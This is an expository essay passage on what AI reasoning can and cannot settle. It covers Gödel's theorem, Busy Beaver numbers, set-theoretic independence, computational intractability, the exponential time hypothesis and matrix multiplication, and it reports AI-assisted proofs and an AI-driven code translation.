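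An AI working by thought alone is a program, so running it lists every statement it will ever accept. If those statements are consistent and include basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that they neither prove nor refute, however fast the AI thinks. This holds even if the AI keeps adding axioms it recognises as true, which is how Lucas believed people can do better than a fixed rule.

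### Busy Beaver numbers

Nobody would ask about G except to prove Gödel's theorem. But the same limit applies to the Busy Beaver numbers, a simply defined sequence of whole numbers that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

They concern Turing machines that start on an endless tape of 0s. A machine has a fixed number of states, and each state has one instruction for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. This machine has two states and starts in state A:

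| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, stop |

One two-state Turing machine writes four 1s and stops on its sixth step. Some others run forever, but no two-state machine that stops takes more than six steps. The Busy Beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before stopping, so BB(2) is 6. BB(1) is 1, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107.

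Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could find out whether a given *n*-state machine ever stops by running it for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. An algorithm that computed every Busy Beaver number would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. People can still work out individual values.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out another that ran longer and then stopped. In 2024 an anonymous contributor called mxdys, building on two years of work by an online group, proved that there is none, so BB(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never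 reach. Counting such machines only once leaves 181,385,789, and the proof establishes whether each one stops. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. The whole proof is written in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and 13 processor cores can check it in about 45 minutes.

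BB(6) was still unsolved in November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. One obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if there have ever been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers come up as irregularly as they seem to, the chance that it ever stops is less than one in 10<sup>200,000,000</sup>, but nobody has proved that it never will.

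Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). Radó called the situation for BB(4) "entirely hopeless" in 1963, and Allen Brady, who later proved that value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove BB(5). Both were wrong, which is a good reason not to treat a hard problem as an impossible one. AI is already helping with BB(6). BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, gives AI solvers much of the credit for a rise in the number of six-state machines settled in September.

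### Why ZFC can settle only finitely many of them

Some later Busy Beaver numbers are beyond ZFC altogether, assuming it is consistent. The smallest machine size for which people have shown this is 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, whose list runs to 21 October 2026. The argument goes like this:

1. Build a 215-state machine that generates every possible proof from the axioms and stops only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever.
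2. ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever, because this would amount to proving its own consistency.
3. Suppose ZFC could prove that BB(215) is some particular number. A calculation of that many steps would show that the machine was still running, so ZFC could prove that it never stops. This contradicts the second step.

ZFC can't prove any value after BB(215) either, because adding unused states to the machine doesn't change what it does. ZFC can therefore settle at most 214 Busy Beaver numbers. The first one it can't settle is between BB(6) and BB(215), and the upper limit has fallen quickly, with some help from AI.

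| States | Date | Who found the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov, who used Claude to formalise the proof |

theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine from November, but it stops only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. That theory is weaker than ZFC, so the machine isn't a record for ZFC. The true limit is probably far lower than 215. Aaronson had conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20), and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he wondered whether the trouble might start as early as BB(7).

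BB(215) is a definite whole number, and a mind that accepted stronger axioms might determine it. But those axioms would fail to determine some later Busy Beaver number. For example, people have built a 493-state machine that shows the same limit for ZFC plus an axiom that certain enormous infinite sets exist.

A 25-state Turing machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is independent of ZFC, it must be true, because if it were false, a finite calculation in ZFC could confirm a counterexample. So a proof that ZFC can't refute the conjecture would also prove the conjecture.

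### The continuum hypothesis

Some statements are independent of ZFC, and their independence gives no hint of whether they are true. The most famous is the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets.

Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, since each *n* pairs with 2*n*. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that a line has too many points to pair off with the whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite size lies between these two, so every infinite set of points on the line is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the whole line.

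In 1940 Gödel published a proof that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis. He showed that any universe of sets satisfying ZF contains a smaller one, made up of only the sets that can be built in stages by explicit definition. This smaller universe satisfies ZFC and the continuum hypothesis. If ZFC refuted the hypothesis, no such universe could exist.

In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. His method, forcing, adds sets to a universe instead of removing them. He added so many points to the line that there were other infinite sizes between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the line. The hard part was doing this without breaking an axiom or making the different sizes equal. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

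In a simpler example, the basic rules of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division don't determine whether 2 has a square root. The rules hold for both the fractions and the real numbers, but only the real numbers include a square root of 2.

AI can prove results of this kind too. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Partition Principle doesn't imply the axiom of choice. The Partition Principle is that a set can't be divided into more pieces than it has members. The axiom of choice is that, for any collection of non-empty sets, one can choose one member from each. Karagila (2026), in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, found the write-up "unclear, muddled".

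### Whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer

In his 1947 essay *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, Gödel argued that ZFC only partially describes the sets that exist, so the continuum hypothesis can be true or false even though ZFC doesn't decide it. He thought mathematicians could look for further axioms and accept one because of its consequences, even if it wasn't obvious, much as physicists accept a theory that explains a lot. He hoped that axioms asserting the existence of very large infinite sets would help. Such axioms do settle many questions that ZFC leaves open, but in 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the standard ones cannot settle the continuum hypothesis.

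W. Hugh Woodin has looked for other kinds of axiom. Around 2000 he argued that the best candidates made the continuum hypothesis false, but about ten years later he came to favour one that would make it true. He changed his mind because of new mathematics, as one would hope if there is a fact to discover. But the reversal also suggests that even a leading expert's judgement about axioms is fragile.

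If Gödel and Woodin are right, a smarter AI could make progress by inventing axioms that nobody has thought of, working out what follows from each, and discarding any that led to a contradiction. A proof checker could confirm that an axiom implies the continuum hypothesis, but not that the axiom is true. People would have to judge the AI's reasons for accepting the axiom, or trust the AI's judgement.

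In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), Joel David Hamkins argues that there are many universes of sets rather than one true one, all equally real, with the hypothesis true in some and false in others. Mathematicians know in great detail how to move between them, and he thinks this knowledge already answers the question. He also doubts that a new axiom could settle it. If someone proved the hypothesis from an axiom that had seemed obviously true, set theorists would start to doubt that the axiom was obvious, because they have spent decades working in universes where the hypothesis is false, and these seem perfectly good to them.

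This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree, but a weaker one against there being a fact to agree on. Mathematicians also know of number systems that obey the usual axioms of arithmetic but contain infinitely large "whole numbers", yet most still think Goldbach's conjecture is simply true or false of the ordinary whole numbers. Hamkins would need either to justify treating sets differently from numbers or to accept that arithmetic also has many equally good versions. On his view, a smarter mind could work out which statements hold together in which universes, but there would be no further fact about whether the undecided ones are simply true.

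Solomon Feferman considered the whole numbers clear enough for every statement about them to be true or false. But the continuum hypothesis depends on the idea of all possible sets of whole numbers, including those that no rule describes, and in a 2011 paper he argued that this idea is too vague to give the hypothesis a definite meaning. As a test, he proposed a set theory that assumes "either true or false" only for statements he counted as definite. He conjectured that this theory can't prove that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and Michael Rathjen proved this in 2016. The proof doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who thinks the hypothesis is definite can reject the test.

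If Feferman is right, even a smarter mind couldn't settle the hypothesis, because the question is too vague to have an answer. Such a mind could replace the hypothesis with more precise questions and answer those, or find out which theorems rely on the vague idea. Some philosophical questions may also be too vague to have answers.

To count against the claim that enough thought reaches every answer, the continuum hypothesis must therefore have an answer that no argument could reveal. On Hamkins's and Feferman's views, it has no such answer.

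### How much of everyday mathematics is affected

The continuum hypothesis makes no difference to which statements about whole numbers can be proved. Gödel's smaller universe has the same whole numbers as the one it came from, and the hypothesis is true there. So if someone proved Goldbach's conjecture using the continuum hypothesis, there would also be a proof without it. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. Such proofs can also do without the axiom of choice, which is why the Busy Beaver results are the same for ZF and ZFC.

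Independence also occurs outside set theory. In 1974 Saharon Shelah showed that ZFC doesn't settle the Whitehead problem, a question about infinite groups that algebraists had expected to answer with an ordinary proof.

Undecidability also affects some very short programs. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) gives a few lines of code for the Laver function. The program returns 0, 1, 2 and 4 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, but its value for 4 is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi proved that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove that the program always finishes. His proof assumes an extremely strong axiom about infinite sets. The limit applies to Peano arithmetic, which is much weaker than ZFC, and not to mathematics as a whole.

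Most famous problems have turned out to need no unusual axioms. One that might have needed them asks how many colours it takes to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2003 Shelah and Alexander Soifer described a similar colouring problem whose answer depends on whether one accepts the axiom of choice, which gave some reason to suspect that the answer to this one might too. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs at least five colours.

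OpenAI's October release ruled out five, so the answer is now either six or seven. The model proved that if any five-colouring existed, there would also be one with a certain regularity, and then that no colouring of that kind exists. The proof has a Lean version. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model had instead found a larger arrangement by a clever search.

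This record may make independence look rarer than it is. Mathematicians mostly choose problems they have some hope of solving, and an independent statement about whole numbers would look just like a very hard one. Cohen's method, forcing, can't show that such a statement is independent, because it never changes which statements about whole numbers are true. If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC, an AI that reasoned only from ZFC could search for a million years without finding a proof or learning that none exists. It might find a proof quickly if it accepted the right additional axiom.

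## Problems that would take too much computation

For some problems, a known algorithm would certainly find the answer, but only after more computation than anyone could ever carry out. Computer scientists call these problems intractable. No speed-up gets a computer past the limits that Turing and Gödel found, but a faster computer can solve larger cases of an intractable problem. How much larger depends on how quickly the computation needed grows with the size of the case.

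### Why a million-fold speed-up adds only 20 choices

Suppose a control panel has *n* on/off switches and a list of rules, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". The task is to find a setting of the switches that obeys every rule. Brute-force search tries every setting in turn. Each added switch doubles the number of settings, so *n* switches have 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Switches | Settings | Time at a billion settings a second | Time a million times faster |
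|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 days | 1 second |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 37,000 years | 14 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

Each extra switch doubles the work, and 20 extra switches multiply it by 1,048,576. So a million-fold speed-up lets the computer handle about 20 more switches, however many it could handle before.

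The speed-up helps far more when the work grows as a fixed power of the input's size. If an algorithm takes *n*² steps, a computer a million times faster can handle an input 1,000 times as large in the same time. If it takes *n*³ steps, the input can be 100 times as large.

### The fastest possible computer

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed at which matter could compute. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the limit is proportional to the system's energy. If all the energy in its mass were used, a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, which would be a plasma at roughly a billion degrees.

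If trying one setting took one operation, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could try every setting of 168 on-off switches in a second. Running for the age of the universe, it could try every setting of 227 switches, and a computer with the mass of the Earth could do the same for 309. A 256-bit encryption key is a set of 256 yes-or-no choices, so the one-kilogram computer would need almost seven billion billion years to try every key.

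Chess has about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. Physics doesn't quite rule out finding perfect play by working backwards from the finished games, but no one is going to do it. At 10<sup>15</sup> positions a second, the faster speed in the table, a computer would take about a trillion times the age of the universe. Lloyd's kilogram would be fast enough to finish in a thousandth of a second, even at a thousand operations per position. But by his estimate a kilogram filling one litre could store only about 10<sup>31</sup> bits, so storing one bit per position would take more than ten trillion kilograms.

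Solving a game may not require examining every position. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, but the team worked out the result only for the 39 trillion with ten or fewer pieces, then searched just enough of the earlier play to connect the opening to them.

In the board game Hex, a proof shows that the first player can always win, on a board of any size, without any search through possible games. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. The game can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then copy that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't provide the winning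 strategy, and it fails for chess, where having to move is sometimes a disadvantage.

### Why hard problems are often manageable

The writer Ramez Naam argued that AI would not improve itself explosively, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such arguments misread what computer scientists have shown about hard problems.

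These results are usually about worst cases, meaning that any algorithm is slow on some inputs, which may be unlike the ones people care about. Programs that solve switch puzzles routinely handle millions of switches and rules, for example in computer security. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. People have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, although the number of possible round trips has more than 386,000 digits.

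Searching for a proof is also a hard problem of this kind. Lean can check a proposed proof quickly, but there are far too many possible texts, even of just one page, to try them all. The AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 didn't have to try them all, because most of them are obviously useless.

A better method can also help more than a faster computer. In the earlier example of P versus NP, checking by brute force whether any selection from a list of a hundred numbers adds up to zero takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. Suppose the computer instead splits the list into two halves of 50, each with about 10<sup>15</sup> selections. It sorts the totals from one half, then takes each total from the other half and looks up its negative among the sorted totals. Apart from the sorting, this takes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps, so the better method helps as much as making the computer a million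 billion times faster.

AI can also find better methods. Aaronson lists several from OpenAI's October release, including one that multiplies two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps. The previous record was about *n*<sup>2.37</sup>.

Often an approximate answer is enough. By 2007 people had found a round trip through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, a difference few delivery companies would pay much to remove.

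Gwern's reply works well against Naam, because an AI can have large effects with answers that are only nearly optimal. It does less to support the claim that enough thought can reach every answer. Chess programs, for example, have beaten every human for years, but their strength doesn't prove whether perfect play ends in a draw.

### When even an approximation is hard

Walsh accepts that AI can often get around worst cases with rules of thumb, but he says these have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence won't be able to solve some problems, even approximately. The Unique Games theorem, which OpenAI's model proved in the October release, is by far the strongest support for this.

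The theorem is about a type of puzzle that *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines precisely. The puzzle is like a party where everyone must wear a hat in one of a fixed number of colours. For certain pairs of guests, a rule matches each colour one guest might wear with exactly one colour for the other. If some choice of hats obeys every rule, finding it is easy. We can pick a colour for one guest, and the rules determine the colours of the guests paired with them, then the next guests, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, we try another colour for the first guest.

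The problem becomes hard as soon as a few rules have to be broken. The theorem says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell parties where almost all the rules can hold at once from parties where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for telling them apart would prove that P equals NP.

This settles how well fast algorithms can do on many other problems. One is the earlier example of splitting a company's staff into two teams to separate rivals, where the known algorithm guarantees 87.8% of the best result. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best earlier result showed only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or 94.1%, was NP-hard, so researchers didn't know whether a fast algorithm could guarantee, say, 90%. The new result shows that none can unless P equals NP.

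Another example in the same paper amounts to placing as few cameras as possible at street corners so that every street has a camera at one or both ends. One fast algorithm never uses more than twice the minimum. Earlier proofs left open the possibility of a fast algorithm that never uses more than about 1.42 times the minimum, but the Unique Games theorem implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably better than twice.

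Aaronson published Dana Moshkovitz's first impressions of the proof. She noticed that OpenAI had also proved the limits for the rival teams and many similar problems directly, so those limits don't depend on the code at the centre of the Unique Games proof. They do depend on P being different from NP, and they concern guarantees for every possible input, so a particular company might still be able to divide its staff perfectly.

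### The exponential time hypothesis

The switch puzzle is called 3-SAT when each rule mentions at most three switches. A fast algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP. Known algorithms beat brute force, but only by a limited amount. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 whose work grows as 1.618<sup>*n*</sup>, or 2<sup>0.69*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of switches. Solving a puzzle with 100 switches this way takes about as much work as a brute-force search over 69. Later algorithms reduced the 69 to about 39.

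In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this share could never fall to zero. Their exponential time hypothesis was that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst cases. Under a stronger version, the unavoidable share approaches 100% as the puzzles' rules get longer.

Both versions are false. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the main algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI announced its own model's refutation on 26 October. Both algorithms count the settings that obey all the rules, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. They need at most about

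2<sup>*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)</sup>

steps, where *C* is a fixed number. As *n* grows, √(log *n*) eventually grows faster than log log *n*, so the share of switches in the exponent shrinks towards zero.

Both companies also produced Lean proofs, though OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Impagliazzo and Paturi are among those studying the refutation of their hypothesis.

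*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle that has three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on.

1. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. With a large puzzle, one would like to divide the switches into groups, count the good settings of each group separately and multiply. Here switch 2 appears in both rules and prevents this.
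2. Count "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. In the second rule only, replace switch 2 with a mixture, (1 − *T*) × switch 2 + *T* × switch 3, where *T* is a number that works like a dial. At *T* = 0 the puzzle is unchanged.
3. Write each rule as a formula that equals 1 when a setting obeys it and 0 when it doesn't. Multiply the two formulas and add up the results for all eight settings. For this puzzle, the total is 5 − 2*T*.
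4. At *T* = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes along a straight line with slope −2, so going back to *T* = 0 gives 5, the right answer.

In a large puzzle the total follows a more complicated curve. The algorithm has to calculate several points on the curve, and the slope at each, to work out the value at *T* = 0. The puzzle also never splits completely, so the groups have to share some information. The difficult part of the proof is keeping the amount of computation low enough.

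### How large a puzzle the new algorithm needs

The share in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly as the number of switches grows. If *C* were 1, it would be about 71% for a million switches and 38% for 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Older algorithms achieve about 39% for a puzzle of any size. Dias and Lima calculate that if *C* were 3, the new bound would not beat even brute force until the puzzle had more than about 10<sup>126</sup> switches.

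The actual thresholds are far higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own settings to work out how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version with the best bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses (here, switches and rules), a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version with the dial does so until the number of switches itself has about three billion digits.

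A clever method doesn't necessarily save time. Dias and Lima found that for puzzles with only a few rules per switch, the proof doesn't guarantee any improvement on brute force until the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which would make the puzzle too large for any computer ever to store.

Later proofs are simpler. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who came up with the main ideas themselves and used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

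The refutation also applies to fewer problems than one might expect. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, notes that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem or for finding numbers in a list that add up to zero. Translating those problems into 3-SAT adds so many extra switches that the gain is lost. For the second problem, splitting the list in half is still roughly the best known method.

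Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one can also be turned into counting the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle, so a practical algorithm for counting them could have made quantum computers less useful. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that their advantage over ordinary computers has probably not changed much.

### What to make of a limit that fell

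Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems were hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these arguments survive almost unchanged if they start from a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. For 3-SAT, the conjecture is that no algorithm can run in 2<sup>*n*<sup>*c*</sup></sup> steps for any *c* below 1, even 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with this because their savings are too small to reach such a running time. A problem that seemed to need about 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps under the old hypothesis still needs more than 2<sup>*n*<sup>0.49</sup></sup> under the weaker one.

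But the new conjecture could be refuted too. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from about two years earlier on why people believed conjectures like these. The main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and found none. People had a second reason to believe that P ≠ NP, which was that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and that seems too good to be true. The exponential time hypothesis had less of this second kind of support, because refuting it did not speed up every problem in NP. The 27 years of failed attempts to refute it turned out to be poor evidence that it was true.

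Some problems are provably hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the work needed to find the winner in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, whether or not P equals NP. Their theorem is about boards of every size, so it doesn't rule out a short proof that perfect play on the ordinary board leads to a draw.

AI has begun to prove limits of this kind as well. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls the conjecture a central algebraic analogue of P versus NP. The conjecture compares two numbers calculated from a square grid. If the grid has *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, the minus signs in the determinant allow a fast calculation. The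 new proofs show that the permanent has no similar shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The best known method for an *n*-by-*n* grid takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, far more than the proofs show are necessary.

### Processes that may have no shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram describes a related limit that he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through essentially every step.

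Stephen Wolfram's favourite examples are rows of black and white cells, where a simple rule determines each row from the one before. Suppose one cell starts black and all the others white. In rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. A formula gives the colour of any cell in the millionth row by comparing two numbers of about 20 binary digits, without working through the earlier rows. In rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The column of colours below the starting cell looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether finding the *n*th colour in that column takes at least about *n* steps.

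Wolfram concludes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that AI will never completely solve science, because it will keep meeting irreducible processes. He also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of how such a row of cells develops. It predicted the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. This is weak evidence of irreducibility, because the network had only about 800,000 parameters and another method might have found a shortcut it missed.

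Wolfram's main argument is based on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, the computations behind complicated natural processes are about as sophisticated as those of any human or AI trying to predict them, so the predictor can't expect to find the result without working through every step. The principle is a conjecture. People have found shortcuts for some processes, such as rule 90, and Wolfram says that every irreducible process has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that one can predict with little work. Astronomers, for example, can predict an eclipse without following every atom in the Moon.

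A narrower claim does have a proof, which is that no program can always tell in far fewer than *N* steps whether another program would stop within *N* steps. If one could, somebody could write a version of Contrary, the program from the proof about the halting problem, that ran this predictor on itself and had enough steps left to do the opposite, making the prediction wrong. This shows that no shortcut works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular natural process lacks one.

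If a process really is irreducible, an AI can still simulate it when it knows the rule and the starting point, and a computer that is a million times faster will get a million times as far in the same time. That is much better than in a brute-force search, where the same speedup allows only 20 extra switches. But the AI would have to compute every step, and being more intelligent would not let it skip any.

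## Programming: what can be worked out and what must be asked or tested

Programming includes at least four tasks: finding the fastest method for a problem, writing code to a specification, proving that the code meets it, and finding out what the specification should be. For an insulin pump, a team might look for a quick way to estimate blood sugar from noisy readings, write the program, and prove that it never gives a single dose above the maximum. Somebody also has to decide what the maximum is and what the pump should do when the battery runs low. An AI limited to thought can attempt all four tasks, but it may lack the information to make those decisions.

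### The fastest way to multiply matrices

Finding fast methods is really a branch of mathematics, and in November 2026 AI settled one of its central questions.

Programs often multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, for example to draw three-dimensional graphics or run neural networks. If one 2-by-2 matrix has *a* and *b* in its top row, and another has *e* and *g* in its left column, the top-left entry of their product is *ae* + *bg*. The other three entries are similar sums, so the whole product takes eight multiplications. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, the same method takes *n*³ multiplications.

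According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes at least eight multiplications. He instead found a way to do it with seven. His method also helps with larger matrices, because each can be split into a 2-by-2 grid of smaller ones, which can be multiplied the same way. For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, it reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

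The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as a power of *n*. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, since any method has to produce all *n*² entries of the product.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Increase in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 8 times |
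| Strassen (1969) | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best bound before OpenAI's | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI (2026) | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

OpenAI's October proof showed that matrix multiplication methods with exponents approaching 9/4 (2.25) exist, but did not construct them. Before the end of the month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) each gave an explicit algorithm.

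Pass's method gets several products out of fewer multiplications. For example, 3 × 4,005 = 12,015 gives both 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15, but this saves no work because 4,005 is a longer number. Pass does something similar with polynomials, but overlaps them so that each becomes only slightly longer. Shifting and adding the results cancels most of the overlapping parts and leaves a gap with room for part of another product. Repeating this in many variables multiplies the saving.

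On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. Suppose some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin. One could then use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. But a separate theorem gives a minimum size for these networks, and the shrinking would eventually go below it.

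The exponent is proved in Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports rebuilding the roughly 258,000 lines of code, which two separate checkers accepted. The written version also gives a minimum for each size of matrix, though the Lean proof doesn't cover this. For two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the minimum is 500 million multiplications or divisions, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method.

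In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident the exponent was 2. He had seen no strong argument for that, but he was still astonished that anyone could prove the exponent was higher. He had expected such a proof to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. On the same evening, OpenAI also released matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies.

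Thought alone has completely settled the exponent, and neither people nor a faster AI can improve on 9/4. But the algorithm won't speed up real programs. Pass calls it "galactic" because the fixed factors that the exponent ignores are enormous. A programmer who wants the fastest method for matrices of a practical size on a particular chip still has to find it separately.

### Problems with no fastest program

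Coppersmith and Winograd (1982) showed in *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication* that every algorithm can be improved on, so even for large matrices there is no best one for an AI to find. If the lower limit on the exponent were 2.25, for example, an AI could find methods with exponents of 2.26, 2.251 and 2.2501, but none with an exponent of exactly 2.25.

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any speed-up, however large, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. For one such problem, whenever a program takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps on an input, its replacement takes at most 100 steps on that input, apart from those exceptions. The replacement can itself be replaced by a faster program, and so on without end. This doesn't lead to programs that take no time at all, because each replacement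 may be slow on a longer list of exceptions.

Blum later showed that no algorithm can turn every program for such a problem into a significantly faster one. An AI asked for the fastest program could correctly reply that none exists, but if it tried to find one, it would never finish. Blum constructed these problems specially to prove the theorem, so they give little reason to think that software such as the pump's has no fastest version.

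### Writing code when the specification already exists

Code is easiest to write when another program already does exactly what the new one should do.

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

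Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but the result doesn't depend on his estimate. The new version passed Bun's entire existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Because the tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, they didn't have to be changed to check the Rust version.

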